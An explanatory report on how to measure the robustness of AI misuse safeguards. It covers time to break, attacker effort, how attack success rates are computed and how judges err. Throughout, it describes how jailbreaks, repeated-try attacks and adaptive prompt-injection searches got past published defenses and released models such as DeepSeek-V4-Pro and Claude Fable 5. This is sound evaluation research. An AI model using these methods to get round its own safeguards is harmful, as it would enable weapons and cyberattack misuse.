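# Time to break new defenses as a measure of robustness progress

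## What is being timed when a safeguard is broken?

In AI security, a safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have added safeguards as their models have become more useful to people planning biological, chemical or computer attacks. Outsiders keep finding new ways past these safeguards after companies fix the old gaps, and it is hard to tell from this cycle alone whether the companies are making progress.

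Researchers usually measure a safeguard's robustness by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack works. They often compute it on a fixed attack set, a list of attacks chosen before testing and not changed in response to the defense. Real attackers do respond to the defense, and an attack designed or adjusted against a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. The alternative is to measure how long a new safeguard lasts against people who adapt, or how much they spend before they break it.

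Attackers usually have to get through several layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests. Separate models called classifiers screen the traffic. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the reply while the model is still producing it and can cut it off partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a pair at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. In a trial on real traffic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a linear probe (in effect a weighted sum of those numbers) over every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent, to a classifier that uses more compute. The probe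 adds almost no compute, since the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

Account monitoring works more slowly, over a customer's whole history. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. Anthropic lists a similar mix of classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for its model Claude Fable 5.

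The account layer is hard to time because banning testers stalls the test, while never banning them makes the measured time too short. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue, telling them when they would have lost an account, and adding a time penalty for each loss. They would set the size of the penalty using a second group of testers who work only on getting around the identity checks.

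A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks yield a single harmful answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though each study sets its own threshold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests leading models), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly gives harmful and accurate information. Sharma and colleagues explain that the difference matters because a person without expertise who wants to carry out a complex process needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check whether they are right, so a single answer is of little use. A red team is the people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

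### One break, three measurements

Calendar time to break runs from a model's public release to the first break that meets a stated standard. Working time to break is the number of person-hours attackers spend before such a break. Attacker cost is the money or computation an attacker can expect to spend before the first such break.

Suppose a company releases a model at 9 a.m. on Monday, and by 9 a.m. on Wednesday two people have a universal jailbreak for it. Each worked five hours, and together they spent $300 on access to the model. The calendar time to break is two days. The working time is ten person-hours, even if they worked at the same time. The $300 excludes their labor, which at $60 an hour would bring the total to $900. The $300 is also only one observation, while attacker cost is an expected value, and another pair with the same skills might have spent $50 or $2,000.

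If the company deploys a working repair on Friday morning, the time from the break to the repair (the fix time) is another two days, which none of the three measures includes.

Each of these numbers depends on when timing starts, when it ends and which attacker is specified. In the table, one of these conventions changes at a time while the safeguard stays the same.

| Convention | Calendar time | Working time | Money spent |
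|---|---|---|---|
| Public release to universal jailbreak, successful pair only | 2 days | 10 person-hours | $300 |
| Start at the announcement, four days before release | 6 days | 10 person-hours | $300 |
| Start at first access: one of the pair had a free preview for two weeks and worked 12 hours on it | 16 days | 22 person-hours | $300 |
| End at the first harmful answer, which came on Monday evening | 11 hours | 2 person-hours | $40 |
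| End when the company confirms the report, the following Monday | 7 days | 10 person-hours | $300 |
| Count nine other pairs who worked as long, spent as much and found nothing | 2 days | 100 person-hours | $3,000 |

The same event can therefore be recorded as a safeguard that lasted eleven hours or one that lasted more than two weeks. All three figures shrink if one harmful answer is enough to count as a break. Including the people who failed does not change the calendar time but multiplies the other two figures by ten. That last row is also the right one for estimating a break rate, the expected number of breaks per hour of attack. Here the rate is one break in 100 person-hours, or 0.01 an hour. Using only the successful pair's hours would give a rate ten times too high.

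### Where published tests start and stop the clock

The end point varies most. Sharma and colleagues gave their red team ten questions and looked for a jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five at half detail, and as universal if it answered all eight. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four companies' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the requests in a domain. A jailbreak that answered six of eight questions would therefore reach one of Cunningham and colleagues' two end points but, at exactly 75 percent, narrowly miss Timm and colleagues' end point, even if both teams graded the individual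 answers alike.

The standard for what counts as a break can completely change the result. Red-teamers put an estimated 1,736 hours into the last system that Cunningham and colleagues built. They found one jailbreak that met the looser standard, after 30 hours, and none that met the stricter one. The safeguard's time to break is therefore 30 hours by the looser standard, but has only a lower limit by the stricter one, because testing ended without a break. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. The two figures also cover different people, since the 30 hours went into the one discovery and the 1,736 hours are the total for everyone who took part.

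Someone also has to decide whether a reported break counts. One participant in the test by Sharma and colleagues seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged the reply. The team therefore did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a measure of how long a deployed product holds out should count such a break, because an attacker can use the harmful text whichever part of the system let it through.

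Grading errors can also distort the measured time to break. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each reply was a jailbreak. The judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1 percent of 749 cases and was inconclusive in another 6.4 percent. If a judge wrongly labels a reply a jailbreak, the recorded time is too short.

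Waiting for a universal jailbreak also has a drawback, because narrower breaks can have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that took months of specialist work to find can score zero on the last of these. A record of breaks would be much more useful if it included each one's severity as well as its date.

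It is harder to observe when an attacker starts working than when they finish. Nobody timed the participants directly, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimates with the participants' own reports. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Logs also miss any work an attacker does without using the target model, such as reading, planning or practising on another model.

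The measured time also depends on the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their system through a bounty program, which pays outsiders for breaks, and no participant found a single jailbreak that drew full answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Either result alone would mislead a reader about the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues care mainly about novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. But they want a red team that is more competent on average than those novices, so that the measured time is more likely to be too short than too long.

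### Effort in place of time

The idea of measuring security this way is older than language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by the probability that it will run for a given time without failing. They wanted an equivalent measure for resistance to attack, but saw that time would rarely be suitable, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach, however weak it is. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead.

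Effort in their sense is a broad quantity. It takes in money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability, and it includes study done offline or on a different system altogether. If E is the effort that the next breach will require, the system's security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. From this follow figures such as the mean effort to the next breach. Littlewood and colleagues insisted that any such figure holds only for a stated "threatening environment", meaning a particular population of attackers and the ways they behave.

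Littlewood and colleagues accepted that calendar time matters, since an owner may want to know the chance that a system will get through its working life unbreached. That chance depends on how breaches vary with effort and how effort varies with time. If A(t) is the total effort that attackers have spent by day t, and everyone's effort counts alike, the chance that the system is still unbroken on day t is R(A(t)). In the invented example, the two-day figure depends on both R and A. If the pair had waited a week before starting, the calendar time would have been a week longer, but the safeguard would have been no stronger. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to treat R alone as the property of the system. This is the best argument for putting working time or cost ahead of calendar time when judging how good a safeguard is.

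Counting everyone's effort alike is a strong assumption. Attackers learn as they go, abandon approaches that fail, and may or may not share what they find. Littlewood and colleagues raised these points themselves, called their work "somewhat tentative", and asked for experiments. A follow-up paper, *On measurement of operational security* by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment on whether researchers could collect the necessary data.

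Several groups have since proposed such measures for AI safeguards, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but they count different things. Clymer and colleagues propose a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each member of a red team, which plots the time spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. They grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Unlike a single number, a curve doesn't require anyone to pick one end point in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, whose team does that work, calls attack time a "pretty rough" metric and says they are working on better ones.

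Topol measures "time-to-jailbreak" in attempts. He sent each harmful prompt to three small models up to ten times and recorded the attempt on which the model first complied. Because the wording never changed, this measures the luck of repeated sampling but not an attacker's ingenuity. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. They base this on the "work factor" of classical security, the computational effort an adversary must expend to breach a system. Timm and colleagues estimate how many dollars an attacker using their toolkit would spend on average before the first universal jailbreak.

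None of these proposals counts days from public release. Anyone who wants calendar time has to calculate it from release dates and dated reports of breaks, and the people who write those reports use different definitions of a break.

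## What does the success rate of a fixed set of attacks show, and what does it miss?

*SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a review of research on jailbreaks and defenses, found that existing test frameworks typically reduce their results to a single number, the attack success rate. Two studies can use that name for quite different calculations.

Suppose a tester has n harmful requests and makes up to K tries at each. A judge marks every reply 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The usual formula is

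ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(J(i,1), J(i,2), …, J(i,K)),

where J(i,t) is the judge's mark for try t at request i. The maximum is 1 if any of the tries worked, so the result is the share of requests for which at least one try worked. Other studies divide successful tries by all tries. If an attacker makes ten tries at each of ten requests and succeeds once with each, the ASR is 100 percent by the first method and 10 percent by the second.

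### Requests and tries

The success rate means little if the requests are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. From ten requests about political activities, the other team had concluded that jailbreaks could get past OpenAI's ban on political uses more than 80 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten was a clear violation, while seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

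The number of tries matters even more. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table applies this formula to three invented models. Each try has a 10 percent chance of success on Model A and a 1 percent chance on Model B, whatever the request. Model C answers the same tenth of requests on every try and never answers the rest.

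| Tries per request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An attacker needs ten tries on average to get an answer from Model A and a hundred to get one from Model B. A test with 1,000 tries per request gives both models a success rate of 100 percent, which hides the tenfold difference in effort. A test with one try per request gives Models A and C the same score, even though further tries would get more answers only from Model A.

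The formula is only a guide because real requests vary in difficulty, but repetition has large effects in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small openly available model, without any jailbreak. The model answered none of them in a single try. After 100 tries at each, a language-model judge counted a success on half the requests, while the team put the figure at about 42 percent from an informal reading.

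Some published comparisons have ignored how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined one in which a new attack scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had a single try. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each try would succeed on 98 percent of requests if it had 392 tries. In their own experiment, they repeated plain requests 50 times and reached 83 percent on a model for which the best published jailbreak had scored 88 percent. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate jailbreaks add little to simply repeating the request.

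Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the budget. Nguyen and colleagues found one attack 32 percentage points ahead of another, but it fell 50 points behind when they changed the number and arrangement of tries.

### The judge

In the same study, one family of attacks succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent of the time according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing it or giving an attacker anything useful.

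Better judges make fewer such mistakes, but still make some. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated judges with human labels. The judge from the test suite JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5 percent of 330 replies, of which people had counted only 73 as successes. The published rates imply 30 false successes and 18 missed ones, so more than a third of the successes this judge reported were wrong. The two kinds of error partly cancelled, giving an ASR of 26 percent instead of 22, but they might not have cancelled with another mix of replies. The best of the six judges, JADES, wrongly counted 3.9 percent of the failed attacks in the same set as successes.

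An imperfect judge would do less harm to comparisons if it made the same errors on every model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a judge that labels about 80 percent of the replies from each correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 90 percent of the successes but also counts 30 percent of the failures as successes, which gives a measured ASR of 60 percent. On the second, it recognises 76 percent of the successes and miscounts 16 percent of the failures, which gives 46 percent. A reader would wrongly infer a 14-point difference in safety. To prevent this, testers would have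 to check the judge separately on each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely do.

### Why old attacks are a poor guide to new ones

The success rate depends on which attacks are in the set, even if every response is judged correctly. A fixed set contains techniques that worked on some earlier model. Developers can train on those techniques or close copies of them, which lowers the success rate even if the model is no harder to attack in a new way.

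Researchers learned this with image classifiers before language models were in wide use. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many attacks find the alteration by following the model's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that some defenses only made the gradient useless to the attacker. Standard attacks failed against these defenses, but attacks adapted to them still fooled the classifier easily. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) describes the same pattern across five years of work. Researchers tested a defense only against static and fairly weak attacks, and a stronger attack soon broke it.

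By 2020 researchers had accepted that they should test defenses with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defenses from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A claim of adaptive testing is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the testers tried hard to break the defense.

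*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that work on language models had returned to testing defenses with fixed or generic attacks. The researchers retested 12 defenses with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist attack. Its developers reported an ASR of 2 percent, but the ASR in the retest was 96 percent. Data Sentinel is a detector, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time. The adaptive ASR was 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, which also relies on training, and 98 percent against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt.

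Only Circuit Breakers and RPO mainly target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The results are therefore more direct evidence about how defenses fail in general than about safeguards against misuse. For seven of these ten defenses, they compared a single standard attack with an automated search that could use up to 800 queries per scenario. These are their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

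| Defense | ASR, standard attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard both had perfect scores against the standard attack, but the search got past MELON more often and in fewer than half as many queries. PIGuard held up better, but the model completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 percent without it. With another model, GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack had a 0 percent success rate under every defense and with no defense, so the result could not show whether any of the defenses helped. The search succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of the same scenarios.

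The last column also includes a real example of two models with equal success rates that took unequal effort to break. With Spotlighting as the defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro and MetaSecAlign both had an adaptive ASR of 99 percent, but the median successful attack took 14 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 on MetaSecAlign. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the effort when there are many such scenarios, as with PIGuard.

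The success rate of adaptive attacks can also miss progress. If it ends up near 100 percent for every defense, it can't show that one has become ten times harder to break than its predecessor. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten at all, and said they were not studying how hard that was. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in a day isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. That is a fair standard for a claim that a problem is solved.

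In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give a small example of a safeguard that looked strong until someone attacked it. They trained a linear probe, like the one described earlier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On ordinary prompts it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the prompts from an adaptive attack, because the attack moved the probe's outputs into the range normal for harmless text.

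### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

Developers still publish refusal rates for their newest models. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent.

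If OpenAI gave both models the same test, this is good evidence that the new training made Astra better at refusing these requests under these attacks. The 32.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only 100 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points.

It is much harder to tell how much extra work the improvement makes for an attacker. *Path to Astra* doesn't state how many requests there were, which attacks OpenAI used, how many tries each request got or how it graded the replies. It refers readers to the model's system card for more detail on testing. Suppose the figures come from single tries, and an attacker can try each request ten times. If the same 8.5 percent of requests always get through and the others never do, the attacker still succeeds on 8.5 percent. If every try has an independent 8.5 percent chance, the attacker succeeds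 on 59 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same two assumptions give 41 percent and more than 99 percent. Astra does better under both assumptions, but under the second, the average number of tries before a success rises only from about 2.4 to about 12, which would be little extra work for a determined attacker.

The figures could also make Astra look weaker than it is. A reply that is not a refusal may still be useless to an attacker, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring may stop attacks that the model itself lets through.

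Besides this test, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites internal and external red-teaming, including new rounds with OpenAI's latest automated attackers, but gives no success rates or hours for that work. Those figures would give a better idea of whether designing a new attack takes longer for Astra than it did for Sol.

### What a fixed set does well

The same release shows that old attacks are well suited to regression testing. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to make sure that the new model still blocks them. A developer can do this automatically for every version of a model, including minor updates for which nobody would assemble a team of experts. Since the inputs stay the same, a sudden rise in the success rate suggests that something in the new version caused it. When the attackers are new, it is harder to tell whether the safeguard is weaker or the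 attackers are better.

A fixed set also gives many observations with little effort. Five hundred requests give five hundred results, while a month of expert work may produce one break or none. Having more results makes small changes much easier to detect, provided that the requests, tries, judge and judge's errors all stay the same.

A high success rate is more informative than a low one. If an attack that anyone can copy from the internet works on a new model, that is enough to show the model is weak. A low success rate for known attacks still has some practical value, because many people who want harmful help will copy an old jailbreak and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such unsophisticated attackers.

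Fixed attacks can even rank models in roughly the right order of robustness. When Nasr and colleagues tested four models without added defenses, the standard attack succeeded 35 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, 30 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 percent on MetaSecAlign and 0 percent on GPT-5 Mini. The adaptive search succeeded 100, 100, 96 and 75 percent of the time on the same models, in the same order, with medians of 14, 13, 37 and 58 queries. The standard attack's success rates were far too low, but the two models with the lowest rates also had the lowest rates under the search. Four models and one attack are too few to rely on, and the results for MELON show that the ranking can be wrong when developers have built a defense with known attacks in mind.

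### Adaptive attacks at several budgets

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of tries. Such a plot distinguishes the three invented models, because their curves differ plainly even where two of them meet. If the attack also adapts to the defense, the curve comes close to measuring effort. Let F(b) be the share of requests that an attacker has broken after spending effort b on each. Then 1 − F(b) is the share still unbroken, which corresponds to Littlewood and colleagues' security function, with requests in place of breaches. Researchers can measure b in tries, or convert it into money or computation.

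Reported this way, ASR and time to break are largely two ways of reading the same data, and most of the objection to ASR goes away. Both still depend on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a contest of more than 500 human participants on 29 scenarios. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69 percent within 800 queries and usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. The search stalled because of its own limits, but its results alone could have made the remaining scenarios look secure.

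How robust a defense looks in the contest also depends heavily on the formula for the success rate. A developer could claim near-perfect robustness because only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching succeeded, even though participants defeated every challenge in the contest.

A larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger test. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a classifier cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74 percent to 3 percent, but a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the budget succeeded 19 percent of the time. A stated budget is therefore useful only with a description of the person or program using it, and the safest success rate to quote is that of the strongest attacker tried.

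Scores from adaptive testing are also harder to repeat and compare than scores from a fixed set. *On Adaptive Attacks* argues that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks and that each needs careful tuning to its defense. Two defenses therefore face different attacks, and part of any difference between their scores reflects the testers' skill and patience. Automated red-teaming could make tests somewhat more repeatable, but results from the 29 scenarios suggest that it still misses breaks that people find.

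A curve that treats each request separately can also be misleading about the effort behind a universal jailbreak. An attacker might spend 30 hours on the first request and a few seconds on each of the next hundred. The average is about 18 minutes per request, but the attacker needed 30 hours to get the first answer. Testers need to record the effort of finding a universal jailbreak separately from the effort of using it.

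The budgets must also be large enough for attacks to break good safeguards. If two safeguards both withstand the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search, a curve that stops there can't show whether the next break would take one more hour or a thousand.

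## How soon after release have safeguards been broken?

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can attack it, and no tester's budget limits the search. Measuring the calendar time to break requires only two dates. Companies announce the release date, but the date of the break usually comes from whoever claims to have made it, and often nobody else checks the claim.

There are few ways to check how soon safeguards have been broken. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute how severe its results are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

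Many of those who report breaks also sell protection against them. *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) is a press release from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated red-teaming and filters. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports results for 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and promotes its own scanner in the same article. SPLX ended its test of an earlier DeepSeek model by calling its own protective prompt "the critical differentiator". NeuralTrust and Tenable also sell security products. These firms have the skills to find real breaks, but they benefit from announcing them early and making them sound serious.

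Others who claim to have broken safeguards have different motives. FAR.AI is a nonprofit. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker, publicizes jailbreaks of new models. Dataconomy (2025) reported the hacker's jailbreak of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are openly downloadable.

| Model and release date | First claim | Claimant | What the claimant reported getting | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
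| gpt-oss, early August 2025 | August 6 | Pliny | Answers on an illegal drug, weapons and malware | None known |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Instructions for explosive devices | OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 6, 2026 | "30 minutes"; announced February 11 | AIM Intelligence | Instructions for making sarin and smallpox | None known |
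| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about April 24, 2026 | May 11, with a jailbreak older than the model | FAR.AI | Help with every harmful request tested | None known |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | June 9 | 0DIN | Success with 11 known jailbreaks, content unstated | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 | By June 12 | Pliny | Information on hacking, chemistry and explosives | Anthropic denied that it was a jailbreak |
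| Claude Fable 5 | June 11 | Amazon | Several software flaws and code exploiting one of them | Anthropic confirmed the output but called the break minor |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | None known | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | None known | | | |

### The claims about GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek

In SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that red-teamers had spent about 5,000 hours on GPT-5. At least three groups then claimed to have broken it within a day of its release. The speed of these claims doesn't show how much the testing achieved, because the testers may have found many worse breaks that OpenAI fixed before release. Also, the two claims that SC Media describes in most detail, from NeuralTrust and Tenable, produced instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are easy to find without a chatbot.

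SPLX's results also depended heavily on whether GPT-5 had protective instructions. The model scored 13.6 percent for safety without them and 57.1 percent with a basic set. Companies that build apps on GPT-5 would normally add some instructions of their own, so few of their customers would use the version that got the lower score. OpenAI replied to SC Media only that it takes steps to reduce malicious use and keeps improving its safeguards.

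The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 is far more serious because it concerns a nerve agent and a pandemic virus, but the evidence for it is weaker. AIM Intelligence wrote that it had bypassed the model's safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release", which could mean half an hour after release or half an hour of work at some point in the next five days. The company named no outside expert who had checked whether the instructions were accurate. It also said it had broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes, again without an outside check.

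DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the clearest record of the models in the table. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested it for FAR.AI on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked plainly. A jailbreak shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request, and they estimated that it took an attacker about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which they estimated at 45 and 150 minutes, each worked 99.6 percent of the time. The jailbroken model did nearly as well as before on ordinary tests of biology, chemistry and coding.

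The publication dates overstate how long DeepSeek V4's safeguards lasted. *Security Stress Test* appeared 17 days after the model's release, but the jailbreak already existed when DeepSeek released it, so the actual time to break was zero. *Limitations & Safety* (2026), an unsigned page of notes on the model, recorded that no independent red-team results had come out in the first three days. The public record showed no breaks that week, even though the jailbreak already existed.

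DeepSeek had a similar problem more than a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to its R1 model, and all 50 worked. DeepSeek released V4-Pro's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), so it can't repair copies people have already downloaded. The jailbreak will keep working on those copies for as long as anyone runs them.

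### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive computer security work. Fable 5 went to the public, so its safeguards had to stop ordinary users from using the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic considered better than those of all but the best human experts.

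Anthropic put unusual effort into Fable 5's safeguards. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

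0DIN ran its catalog of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 as soon as the model came out, and 11 of them worked. Hall reports that 130 worked against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Claude Opus 4.8, two earlier Anthropic models. The number therefore fell by 30 percent from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by 88 percent from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

This is some of the best public evidence that Anthropic's safeguards have improved, although part of the last drop may not be real. Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. The older models had also been available for longer, and the catalog may include jailbreaks that people developed on them. Hall doesn't state how large the catalog is, what counted as working, or what the 11 jailbreaks produced, which could be anything from a rude joke to a serious cyberattack.

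The counts also show a weakness of calendar time as a measure. If at least one of the catalog's jailbreaks worked on each model on the day it was released, the time to break is zero for all three models, and the measure would not reflect a drop of more than 90 percent in the number of working jailbreaks.

### The public claim and Amazon's report

Within three days of Fable 5's release, Pliny published screenshots and claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* says the screenshots covered cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the claim as true and reports that the restriction on cyberattacks had been broken.

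Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It said Pliny had gotten around the model's own refusals by prompting it, but not around the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. No outside party seems to have settled the matter. Even by Anthropic's account, one layer of safeguards failed, though an attacker seeking help with a weapon would still have had to get past the others.

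Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. The company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share a report on a jailbreak, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

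The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Hall attributes the suspension to Pliny's post, but Axios' sources and Anthropic, who were much closer to the events, both point to Amazon's report.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how bad the break was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak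 had given access only to routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted it knew few of the details.

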